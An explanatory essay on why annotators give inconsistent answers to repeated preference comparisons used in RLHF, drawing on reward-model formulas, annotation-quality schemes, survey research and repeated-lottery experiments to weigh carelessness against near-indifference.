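# Whether inconsistent preference judgments come from careless annotators or close comparisons

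## Repeated judgments in preference data

Companies that build AI language models pay annotators to judge which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then train the models on those judgments. Suppose the prompt asks for a message to a landlord about a broken boiler. Response A is three polite sentences, while response B is longer and lists the dates of earlier complaints. An annotator picks A on Monday, then picks B when the same pair comes up again on Thursday. The company now has two contradictory judgments from the same person. It can keep both, keep one, discard both, or begin to doubt all of the annotator's other judgments.

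How best to handle a changed answer depends on why it changed, and the two labels alone are not enough to determine the reason. The annotator may have been tired on one of the days and clicked without reading, or may have read both responses carefully on both days and found little to choose between them.

A *comparison item*, or item, is a prompt with two responses for an annotator to judge. A *flip* occurs when an annotator sees the same item a second time and gives a different answer. The *flip rate* of an annotator, an item or a whole dataset is the share of repeated judgments that are flips.

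### From comparisons to a reward model

The comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and response. Third, the developer adjusts the original language model until its responses receive higher rewards. Annotators never see most of the responses the reward model scores, so a label matters mainly through what the reward model generalises from it.

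Comparisons of this kind are still one of the two dominant forms of training feedback for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). The other is the rubric, a written list of criteria. AI judges now supply many of the comparisons. Lambert reports that academic work finds their labels about as useful as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

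The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and P(A over B) is the probability that a judge prefers A. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give about 0.73. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, explains that this difference is the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one response to the other.

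Training aims to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each label, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, and adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 for Monday's choice of A and 1.31 for Thursday's choice of B, for a total of 1.63. The total is lowest when the two rewards are equal, which makes the penalty 0.69 for each label.

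If the developer keeps both labels, they pull the rewards of A and B together. If it keeps only Monday's, that label raises A's reward and lowers B's, and taken alone it would widen the difference without limit, because a larger difference always lowers the penalty. If it deletes both, the rewards of A and B depend entirely on what the model has learned from other items. Had the annotator judged the pair four times and chosen A three times, the difference with the lowest penalty would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The formula can therefore account for answers that change, but developers make less use of this in practice, since most items get a single answer from each annotator. Many developers let annotators say that one response is "much better" or only slightly better, but they commonly reduce the answer to a plain win or loss before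 training.

### Self-consistency and agreement between annotators

*Self-consistency* is one minus the flip rate, and is also called intra-annotator agreement or test-retest agreement. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes the standard way to measure it, which is to give the same annotator some of the same items again later. Someone who guesses between two responses will match their own earlier answer half the time, so a self-consistency of 50 per cent is no better than chance. Repeats cost money and also lengthen the work, which brings more of the fatigue and inattention they are meant to detect.

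Inter-annotator agreement differs from self-consistency in that it measures the share of pairs of annotators who give the same answer to the same item. Suppose ten annotators compare the two messages to the landlord more than once. Five like brevity and choose A every time, while the other five like detail and always choose B. Self-consistency is 100 per cent, but only 20 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree, or 44 per cent. Now suppose all ten choose B on Monday, the company sends round new guidelines in favour of short answers on Tuesday, and all ten choose A on Thursday. The annotators agree perfectly in each session, but their self-consistency is zero.

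The guidelines in that example are needed to explain why agreement is higher than self-consistency. If annotators answer independently, and each has a fixed probability of choosing A on a given item, then average self-consistency can never fall below average agreement between annotators. The gap equals the average squared difference between two annotators' probabilities, so it is zero when all annotators are alike and grows as their tastes diverge. Agreement can exceed self-consistency only by luck in a small sample or because something shifts everybody's answers at once.

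*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) makes the main case for measuring both how consistently annotators repeat their own judgments and how much they agree with each other. Under its proposed grid, an item probably invites several legitimate views if annotators are consistent but disagree with each other, and is straightforward if they are consistent and agree. Inconsistency combined with disagreement suggests that the item is ambiguous or difficult, or that the annotators did poor work. Abercrombie and colleagues expect agreement without consistency to be rare, and to result from systematic error or a change in values across a population.

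They then tried the grid on four language-labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive. From each task they took 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and they had their own annotators label them twice, two weeks apart. The 16 who completed everything matched their own earlier labels 74 per cent of the time and one another's 67 per cent of the time. If the answers were independent, about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between people would remain even if every annotator had the same tastes, because each annotator's own labels vary that much between sessions. Only 9 per cent of items fell in the corner of the grid that the team expected to be nearly empty.

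However, the grid did not prove reliable for diagnosing causes. Two experts classed each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classes had no significant relation to the agreement figures. This was a weak test, because the experts often disagreed with each other. Even with better experts, the grid would not separate ambiguous items from careless work, because both fall in the corner where the two measures are low. A company with a flipped label needs to tell those two explanations apart.

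Few datasets would allow anyone to test whether inconsistent preference judgments come from careless annotators or close comparisons. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-consistency, meaning how often annotators give the same answer when they judge an item again. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Shvets (2026) still describes self-consistency as measured far more rarely than agreement between people (*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*).

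### Carelessness or near-indifference

When an annotator labels the same item differently the second time, one explanation is carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a quality-control scheme on this explanation. A company slips duplicate items into an annotator's work, counts how often the two labels match, and ties pay to the result. In the paper's model, an annotator either commits fully to an item or picks a label at random. A committed annotator may still change an answer, but Liu and colleagues expect this to happen rarely. The scheme is appealing because it needs no correct answers or experts. It also doesn't penalize annotators for unusual tastes, since it compares their labels only with their own earlier ones.

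The model makes the simplifying assumption that a committed annotator is equally likely to change an answer on every item, however close the two responses are. Liu and colleagues interpret a near 50-50 preference as a split between people who favour A and people who favour B, and do not consider that a single person might also waver between the two. If individuals do waver, an annotator may score low only because the items they happened to receive twice were close. Liu and colleagues do recognise a similar problem for outside inspectors, who would struggle to tell a diligent annotator's labels from a lazy one's when most items are close.

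The other explanation is a small *utility gap*, the amount by which an annotator values one response more than the other. When the gap is close to zero, the item is a *near-tie* for that person, and their answer can depend on which response they read first or which merit they had in mind that day. Many tasks add to the problem by offering no "about the same" option, which, as Amidei points out, forces annotators to state a preference even when they have no clear one. On this explanation, a changed answer on a near-tie correctly reflects a small gap, so both labels should be kept.

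Both explanations can apply to one person, who may answer at random now and then (the *lapse rate*) and otherwise follow the utility gap more or less reliably (the *precision*). Answers from people who have no preference fit neither explanation neatly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether RLHF labels record real preferences. They accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they would exclude or give less weight to a *non-attitude*, an answer that a person gives to complete the task while holding no preference on the matter. In one dataset, the same annotator rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This distinction seems hard to apply to a single flip, because a person with no view and a person with two nearly balanced views would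 produce the same pair of labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain inconsistent judgments, because the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. This counts against the idea that a few careless annotators cause the problem. It is weaker evidence about any particular answer, since an annotator who was alert for the check can lose focus ten items later.

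### What a consistency filter deletes

A *consistency filter* is a rule that deletes data when repeated answers disagree. It can delete a single judgment, an item, or everything by one annotator, and these amounts differ enormously. Suppose each annotator in a project judges 500 items and sees 25 of them a second time, and four annotators judge every item.

If the company deletes only the contradictory judgment on the landlord's message, it loses two labels and keeps the other three annotators' judgments of the pair. This does little to guard against carelessness, because it can catch random answers only on the 25 repeated items, and it misses the half of those where the second answer happens to match the first.

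If a company deletes an item because one annotator's repeated judgments conflict, it also loses the other three annotators' labels, whether or not they found the choice difficult. A company might do this because it thinks the item is defective, with a confusing prompt or two responses that hardly differ. If the inconsistency comes from near-indifference, this is the rule that most directly targets near-ties, but it may discard one person's firm preference because the choice was a near-tie for someone else.

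Deleting the annotator removes 525 labels, including those for 475 items that the annotator saw only once. Companies would normally set a threshold for this, such as a maximum number of flips in the 25 repeats. Deletion is reasonable if the annotator was careless, since carelessness is a trait of the person and will have affected the rest of the work. But if the annotator had a run of close items, or has tastes that make many pairs close, the company loses several hundred sound labels and a point of view. Deletion can also remove more of one viewpoint than another. In a dataset where people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were on average 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Their measure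 compared ratings of similar prompts, since nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice, so some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between the prompts.

Whether filtering out inconsistent judgments helps or harms therefore depends on their cause. It helps if they come from carelessness, because it removes random labels and leaves those that reflect what people value. If they come from close comparisons, filtering removes the hard items and leaves mostly easy ones, so the reward model gets little guidance on pairs where one response is only slightly better. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) makes the same distinction for labelling in general, between errors such as slips of attention and plausible variation. She notes that training only on items with high agreement can give worse results and wastes data, though she is referring to agreement between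 annotators.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal histories. After three days, ten of them repeated 75 of the judgments. They made the same choice in 17 of 29 cases where their preference had been slight and 34 of 46 where it had been strong. The researchers therefore restricted their modelling to strong preferences, although a difference of this size could be due to chance in such small samples. This left 291 of the 821 usable judgments, excluding 148 ties and 382 slight preferences. The reward model's reported accuracy of 72.8 per cent applies only to those 291.

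## Why the same annotator answers the same comparison differently

To compare two responses, an annotator thinks of reasons to prefer one or the other, weighs those reasons, and clicks. Chance can enter at each stage, and economists have a model of random choice for each. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) gives a similar account of how people answer survey questions, with an extra first step of working out what the question is about.

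### Three stages at which chance can enter

An annotator comparing the two messages to the landlord might happen to think on Monday about how little time landlords have, and pick the short message. On Thursday the same annotator might think about the need for a written record, and pick the one with the dates. Neither choice is a mistake, given what came to mind. Economists call this a *random preference* model, in which people always choose what they prefer at that moment, but the preference varies.

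In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold opposing considerations on most political issues and answer from whichever ones are easiest to recall. One man they cite could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. His answers varied because he had conflicting opinions rather than no opinion.

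It is less clear how many changed answers start at this stage. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people to choose between two hypothetical political candidates, then showed them the same pair again a few questions later. If passing considerations caused the changes, answers should have become more stable when the same priming question came before both showings, but five different primes made almost no difference. However, they also tracked eye movements, and people whose gaze paths differed more between the two showings changed their answers more often. The gaze result is probably the better guide to annotation, because annotators choose which parts of a long response to read closely.

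Even if the annotator has the same considerations in mind on both days, they still have to judge whether brevity outweighs the list of dates, and that judgment won't be exactly the same each time. In a *Fechner* model, each option has a fixed value to the person, who perceives it with some random error. The error changes the choice only when it is larger than the gap between the two values, so inconsistent choices are most common on close comparisons. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, found this pattern in repeated choices between lotteries.

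They also tested whether people vary their choices on purpose, to divide them between two options they like about equally. Participants more often accepted an offer to let chance decide when the lotteries were close. But the mixtures they chose did not match how often they switched between repeated choices, and they took a coin flip only 4.5 per cent of the time when it cost money. An annotator who switches answers is therefore unlikely to be deliberately reporting that both responses are fine.

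There is some evidence that annotators sometimes struggle to weigh AI responses against each other. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. Annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice, which the researchers took as a sign of indecision. However, the study compared different people's answers and did not ask anyone to judge the same item twice.

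In the last stage, the annotator records the answer. An annotator may prefer A and click B, or may click without having read either response. Economists call this a *tremble* and model it as a fixed probability that the person answers at random, whatever the options are. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden have estimated how often trembles happen in choices between lotteries. In annotation, the more worrying case is clicking without reading, because the annotator then skips recall and weighing.

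In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent two seconds on a pair of candidates changed their answer about half the time, as if they were tossing a coin. The rate fell to 22 per cent at around ten seconds and stayed there however long people took. Randomly assigned time limits produced a similar drop, from about 50 per cent at two seconds to 26 per cent at six. Haste therefore causes some of the changed answers, but not all of them, since more than a fifth of answers changed even among people who took their time.

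### The lapse-and-precision formula

Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, report problems with using either a tremble model or a basic Fechner model alone. The tremble model's constant error rate is inadequate in most circumstances because it is the same whatever the options are. The basic Fechner model predicts that people will pick plainly inferior options much more often than they do.

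Researchers on preference data have used both kinds of model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set them out as alternatives. One is the commit-or-guess model behind the duplicate-item scheme. In the other, low commitment makes every answer follow the rewards less closely. A single formula can hold both:

p = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(βΔ)

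Here p is the probability that the annotator picks A each time they see the comparison. The utility gap Δ is how much more they value A than B, and it is negative if they prefer B. The precision β is how reliably their answers follow that gap when they are attentive, and the lapse rate λ is the probability that they answer at random. The function σ is the one from the Bradley-Terry formula.

With probability λ the annotator lapses and picks A half the time, which gives the term λ/2. With probability 1 − λ the annotator attends and picks A with probability σ(βΔ), which gives the term (1 − λ)σ(βΔ). If β is zero, even an attentive annotator is guessing, and if β is very large, they nearly always choose the response they value more. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses σ(βΔ) to simulate human annotators, with β normally set to 1.

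The answers depend only on the product of the annotator's precision β and the utility gap Δ, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every Δ. The formula also has no separate term for the considerations that come to mind for the annotator, so if those vary a lot from day to day, the variation shows up as a lower β.

A single β for each annotator is a simplification. Butler and colleagues had 138 students choose repeatedly between bets, and found that the amount of noise depended on which bets they were comparing. When the alternative was a certain sum of money, choices involving a fairly safe bet were less noisy than those involving a risky one. When the alternative was riskier than either bet, choices involving the fairly safe bet were noisier. Something similar must happen with text. If two messages to the landlord are identical except for one spelling mistake, the utility gap is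 tiny, but a careful annotator will pick the correctly spelled one every time.

The flip probability follows from p. An annotator can pick A and then B, with probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, with the same probability. Adding the two gives

f = 2p(1 − p)

The probability that the two answers differ is zero when the annotator is certain to pick the same response and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. Jenke and King derive the same expression. It holds only if nothing relevant has changed between the showings and the annotator does not remember the first one.

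### A careful annotator and a careless one

Suppose two annotators both have a precision of 1. The careful one never lapses (λ = 0), and the careless one clicks at random on a fifth of items (λ = 0.2). Each judges some close items, with a utility gap of 0.5, and some clear ones, with a gap of 4.

| Annotator | Picks the preferred response, Δ = 0.5 | Flip rate, Δ = 0.5 | Picks the preferred response, Δ = 4 | Flip rate, Δ = 4 |
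|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (λ = 0) | 62% | 47% | 98% | 3.5% |
| Careless (λ = 0.2) | 60% | 48% | 89% | 20% |

On the close items, it is almost impossible in practice to tell the two annotators apart. The careful one already changes answers nearly as often as someone choosing at random, so random clicks add few changes. The two rates differ by about one percentage point, and detecting that difference with conventional statistical confidence would take more than 30,000 repeated judgments from each annotator. On the clear items, the careless annotator changes answers nearly six times as often as the careful one, so about 55 repeated judgments from each would be enough.

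The table also shows how a company could dismiss the wrong person. Suppose it repeats 25 items for each annotator, and by chance the careful one gets close items while the careless one gets clear ones. The careful annotator will flip on about 12 items and the careless one on about 5, so any cutoff between 5 and 12 would remove the careful annotator and keep the careless one. A much smaller difference in items can still hide the difference in care, because a careful annotator whose items all had gaps of about 2 would flip 20 per cent of the time, as often as the careless one.

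This is a problem for Liu and colleagues' duplicate-item scheme, which assumes a single low flip rate for committed annotators. Close items may also be common. Liu and colleagues describe the preference as vague for most items in three of the four preference datasets they examined, although by "vague" they mean that people disagree with each other, not that each person wavers.

Carelessness may also mean low precision, as when an annotator skims every item but never clicks blindly. With β at 0.5 and no lapses, the flip rate is 49 per cent at a gap of 0.5 and 21 per cent at a gap of 4, very close to the rates for the careless annotator in the table. The two annotators' flip rates would differ clearly only on items with larger gaps. At a gap of 8, the skimmer's rate falls to 3.5 per cent, while the random clicker's stays at about 18 per cent because random clicks don't depend on how obvious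 the answer is.

### When something changes between the two showings

The formula uses the same p for both showings, which is wrong if the annotator has really changed their mind between them. Someone whose probability of picking A drops from 90 per cent to 10 per cent will flip 82 per cent of the time. Neither lapses nor close comparisons can raise the expected flip rate above 50 per cent, so a rate well above that suggests preferences or instructions have changed.

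Zaller and Feldman point out that, below 50 per cent, two answers are not enough to distinguish a lasting change from random variation. Showing the comparison more times helps, because an annotator who has changed their mind will tend to answer A, B, B, while one who is wavering could just as easily answer A, B, A. Zaller and Feldman report that almost all the instability appears to be random in political surveys with three or five rounds of interviews. Annotators may differ from survey respondents, because their employer can change the guidelines at any time.

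Learning can also change an answer. After a few hundred items, an annotator may notice that confident medical answers often contain errors and start rating such answers lower. The second label is then better than the first. Fatigue makes later labels worse, and Liu and colleagues list exhaustion among the common reasons for poor labels from annotators who mean no harm.

Suppose an annotator judges clear items (Δ = 4) without lapsing in the morning, then judges them again in the evening, when they click at random 40 per cent of the time. Their flip rate will be 22 per cent, about the same as that of the careless annotator in the table. If a company deletes all of this person's work because of the flips, it will lose the morning labels, which were all made with full attention.

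Attention also varies for reasons unrelated to the length of the work. When Jenke and King interrupted people to ask about the question they had just seen, 26 per cent said their minds had wandered. Their flip rate was 10 percentage points higher than the 21 per cent among people who had stayed on the question. People who were very preoccupied with other worries before the survey flipped 13 points more often than those who were not preoccupied at all. An annotator's lapse rate is therefore better seen as an average over some period than as a fixed trait.

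Unlike these factors, remembering the first answer hides flips, because an annotator who recognises the item may repeat the earlier choice, perhaps to appear consistent. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, found that 60 per cent of respondents could reproduce an earlier answer after about 20 minutes, and estimated that 17 per cent of these did so from memory. The others presumably still held the same view or guessed correctly. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some people remembered their answers even after four months, though far fewer than in studies that repeated questions within a single survey. People were more likely to remember extreme answers, so memory may hide more flips on items where the annotator felt strongly.

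If an annotator remembers and repeats the first answer on 30 per cent of repeated items, the careful annotator's flip rate on close items falls from 47 to 33 per cent. Applying the formula to that lower rate without allowing for memory would give a utility gap of about 1.3 instead of the true 0.5. Jenke and King think memory had little effect in their own design, partly because none of the 9,472 people in earlier, similar surveys mentioned seeing a repeated question. That is not very strong evidence, as people can recognise a question without mentioning it. A letter about a broken boiler is also probably easier to recognise than a table of candidates' attributes.

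### Indifference and non-attitudes

The formula assumes that the annotator has a utility gap, even if it is zero, but someone with a non-attitude has no gap at all. The idea comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used repeated interviews with the same American voters over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

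Converse proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. If 13 of 20 people gave the same answer twice, the model would imply that 6 had real opinions and 14 were guessing, 7 of whom matched by chance. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse attributed this to a small group who had really changed their minds.

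The good fit is stronger evidence against lasting changes of opinion than for non-attitudes. If nobody guessed, and everyone instead had a steady leaning that led them to the same side about 77 per cent of the time, there would also be 13 matches in 20. Both accounts predict the same share of people who give one answer three times running, a little under half. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Hill (2001) extended Converse's model to include people who change their opinions for good reasons, and concluded that the unstable group was not simply answering at random.

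Converse answered the charge that the questions were vague by pointing to people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. They gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the wording was clear enough for them. This shows that interest in a subject matters, but not that everyone else had no opinion, since people who care about an issue probably also have larger utility gaps.

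An indifferent annotator sees what each of two messages to a landlord does well and finds them about equally good. Their utility gap is near zero, and σ(0) is 0.5, so they change their answer about half the time when the comparison is repeated. Another annotator compares two explanations of a tax rule in a country they know nothing about. They have no basis for valuing one over the other, so they pick one to finish the task. If they choose arbitrarily, they will also change their answer about half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that random utility models, which include the Fechner model, do not distinguish between these cases.

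They suggest looking at the content instead. If the item gives people little reason to prefer either answer, as with the routine reply to "Hello", an unstable answer probably reflects a non-attitude. If the item raises real considerations that conflict, the person is more likely to be putting together a preference on the spot. This test seems reasonable for greetings, but it would miss the non-attitude in the tax example, where the content matters a great deal but the annotator can't judge it.

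Changing one of the responses would be more informative. If the company cuts a rambling paragraph from the longer message to the landlord, the indifferent annotator should choose that message more often. Correcting a serious error in one of the tax explanations would make no difference to someone who could not recognise the error. The test is imperfect, because an annotator torn between two strong considerations might not respond to a small improvement either.

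Non-attitudes do not always produce flips, because an annotator with no view may follow a rule that gives the same answer each time, such as always choosing the longer response. Always choosing the response on the left also gives the same answer if the company shows the pair in the same order both times. If the company randomizes the order each time, the flip rate returns to about 50 per cent.

The distinction matters because contradictory labels pull the reward model's scores for the two responses together. That is the right result for the messages to the landlord, which the annotator values about equally. But one of the tax explanations may be correct and the other badly wrong, and the annotator's guesses would train the reward model to score them the same.

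## Repeated-choice experiments outside AI

A changed answer is poor evidence that two options were close unless someone has measured the closeness in another way. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every inconsistent choice as a sign of indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*). Under that rule, an annotator who clicked without reading would seem indifferent about nearly everything.

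Experiments with lotteries can help distinguish careless choices from close ones. Participants choose between pairs of gambles, and the experimenter plays out one of their choices for real money, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. Because a gamble consists of only a few amounts and probabilities, the experimenter can build pairs in which one option is plainly better. The experimenter can also estimate how much a person values a gamble from that person's choices between other gambles.

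### How many reversals are lapses

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, analysed the choices of 92 people who each answered 45 problems twice. On ordinary problems, people reversed their choice 18.3 per cent of the time. On the few problems where one gamble was plainly better, they picked the worse one only 13 times in 920.

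Together, these figures rule out the idea that people have fixed preferences and change their answers only because they sometimes pick at random, at a constant rate. To reverse 18.3 per cent of their choices, people would have to pick at random on about 20 per cent of problems, and half of those picks would land on the option they liked less. They would then have chosen the plainly worse gamble about 94 times in 920, but they chose it only 13 times. Those 13 choices imply random picks on about 3 per cent of problems, which would reverse only about 3 per cent of choices.

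However, a model without trembles could not explain all the choices either. The best-fitting model combined trembles with random preferences, meaning that a person's taste for risk varied from one choice to the next. That variation explains why someone might take the safer gamble once and the riskier one later, but not why anyone would choose a plainly worse gamble, because people want more money whatever their taste for risk. Without trembles, the model gives those 13 choices a probability of zero.

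The estimated tremble rate at the start of the experiment was about 4 per cent in one group of participants and 11 per cent in the other, and it fell as they gained experience. Even if the rates had stayed that high, trembles alone would have caused reversals only about 4 per cent of the time in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, so most of the reversals had some other cause.

The 13 bad choices probably understate inattention, though. Someone who skims the numbers may still notice when one gamble is better in every respect, yet choose inconsistently on an ordinary problem. Some of the reversals may therefore come from low effort.

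### Measuring closeness from separate choices

If most reversals are not trembles, close comparisons may account for many of them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that inconsistent choices were most common on close comparisons, and they measured closeness separately from the repeated choices. They showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, with other pairs in between. Each lottery paid one of four equally likely amounts. The students also chose once from each of 20 other pairs. The team used those 20 choices to estimate each student's risk aversion, and then calculated the gap in utility, for that student, between the two lotteries in each of the 37 repeated pairs.

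They estimated the utility gaps from separate choices because using the same choices that the gaps are supposed to explain would be circular. Suppose a participant makes every choice by tossing a coin. By luck, the participant will pick the same lottery all four times for some pairs and split two against two for others. Fitting utilities to those choices will tend to produce large gaps for the first group and small gaps for the second, so the participant will appear more consistent when the gap is large. Utilities estimated from 20 other coin tosses would show no such pattern.

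Each student answered each pair four times, and in 18.8 per cent of cases the four answers were not all the same. This figure is not comparable with the 18.3 per cent that Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden found, because four showings give people more chances to change their minds than two. Comparing every two showings of the same pair gives a flip rate of about 10 per cent in the Zurich data.

Inconsistency varied greatly with the kind of pair:

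| Kind of pair | Example (four equally likely payouts) | Difference in average payout, all pairs of this kind | Students who gave inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (4 pairs) | 10, 10, 90, 90 or 32, 45, 45, 56 | 0 to 7.25 | 50.5% |
| Intermediate (30 pairs) | 25, 25, 76, 76 or 27, 36, 36, 46 | 1 to 45 | 16.2% |
| Easy (2 pairs) | 85 for certain or 12, 14, 16, 96 | 15 and 50.5 | 1.5% |
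| One option plainly better (1 pair) | 103 for certain or 98 for certain | 5 | 3.9% |

Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between the average utility gap and average consistency was 0.71. The gap was much worse at predicting whether a particular student would waver on a particular pair, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in consistency. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because chance affects whether a wavering person switches within four tries, and 20 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's taste for risk. But a company with one contradictory pair of labels has to judge an individual case, and in this experiment even a separate estimate of closeness would have done little to explain an individual case.

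The bottom row of the table is an exception to the rule that people choose inconsistently when the gap is small. The difference in average payout between 103 and 98 is about as small as in the hard example, yet only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent. They could see that 103 is more than 98 without weighing risk against reward. The two messages that differed only by a spelling mistake are a similar case.

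### Whether people change their answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, argue that people often vary their choices deliberately. Someone torn between a safe gamble and a risky one may want some chance of getting each. If the experimenter will pay out one choice at random, that person can get this mix by picking the safe gamble once and the risky one the next time.

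In one experiment, 80 students answered ten questions three times each, with the repeats spread out and no warning that questions would come up again. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and were told beforehand that they would. Even then, 71 per cent of the students changed at least one answer, compared with 90 per cent when the repeats were spread out. If they had switched because their mood or their reading of the numbers changed over time, the switching should have mostly stopped when the repeats were seconds apart. On each of the four hardest questions, between 33 and 48 per cent of the students switched when asked three times in a row.

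The students' explanations suggest that they switched on purpose. Two coders classified what the students wrote and agreed on 52 of those who had switched within a row. Of these, 41 had switched deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify, and only one gave indifference as the reason. And 29 per cent of all the students paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide.

When the stakes of the bets were ten times higher, 13 of 26 students still changed their answer when asked the same question three times in a row. Among students choosing between payments at different dates, 34 per cent switched, as did 42 per cent of those choosing how to divide money between themselves and two others.

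Agranov and Ortoleva also argued that closeness in expected utility did not explain the switching. They called a question easy if one lottery was clearly better and hard if neither was. Nearly all the switching happened on hard questions, and once their analysis controlled for this label, differences in expected utility added little predictive power.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard/easy label itself measures closeness. In the original experiment, the two average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens on hard questions and by at least 15 on easy ones. An analysis that includes both the label and the utility gap cannot reliably separate their effects. The Zurich experiment therefore added 30 new pairs, most with gaps between those of the hard and easy questions. Inconsistency on the new pairs also fell between the levels for hard and easy questions.

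This answers the original analysis well, but closeness may not be the only thing that makes a choice hard. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues restricted their own data to the seven original questions and added the hard label, the estimated effect of the utility gap fell by more than half, while the label still predicted inconsistency. They attribute this to the overlap between the two measures. Alternatively, a conflict between safety and a high payout may make people waver more than the size of the gap alone would suggest.

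Students' repeated choices rarely matched the mixtures they later asked for, which also counts against deliberate switching. After the repeated choices, the team returned to each pair and let each student either choose one lottery for certain or ask for a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of getting the first lottery and otherwise the second. Students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. If they had been switching earlier to obtain that mixture, their four choices should have had the same proportions, but they did so in only 15 per cent of these cases.

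A student who chose at random with the desired probabilities would match them exactly in four tries only about 40 per cent of the time. Still, 15 per cent is far below that, and in 61 per cent of the cases the student had picked the same lottery all four times. There was also a mismatch in the other direction, since students turned down a mixture and took one lottery for certain in about half of the cases where their repeated choices had been inconsistent.

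The finding about repeats in a row holds despite this criticism. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when an experiment makes the opportunity obvious, although they note that announcing three identical questions may lead participants to think they are supposed to vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data cannot rule out that people's valuations change each time they see a question, even when the repeats are seconds apart.

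In a later experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 221 people saw seven pairs repeatedly without being told that the pairs would recur, which is more like the situation of annotators who receive hidden duplicates. Of the 198 who noticed the repeats, 167 said they had tried to be consistent, and only 10 of the others mentioned hedging or something like it. Participants nevertheless gave inconsistent answers to 32 per cent of the pairs. Annotators have even less reason to hedge, because their choices do not usually determine a payout that they could spread across two options.

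### Whether practice makes people consistent

If people waver because a task is new to them, they should become more consistent as they repeat it. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) tested this at the University of Warwick in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. In their first experiment, 155 people went through 50 pairs of gambles four times. In the second, 28 people went through 75 pairs 12 times, over three days within a week. Two answers by the same person to the same pair matched 80.7 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 76.0 per cent in the second, for flip rates of about 19 and 24 per cent.

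These figures leave out people who failed an attention test. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 11 of the 166 recruits for picking the plainly better gamble fewer than 10 times in 12. That standard removes almost everyone who answers entirely at random. But a person who clicks at random on a fifth of the items would pass about 89 per cent of the time, and those random clicks alone would make that person flip 18 per cent of the time. The test therefore does not show that the remaining flips came from attentive people. Stronger evidence about the cause is that people in the first experiment flipped more often when the average payouts were close, although the evidence for this pattern was weak in the second experiment.

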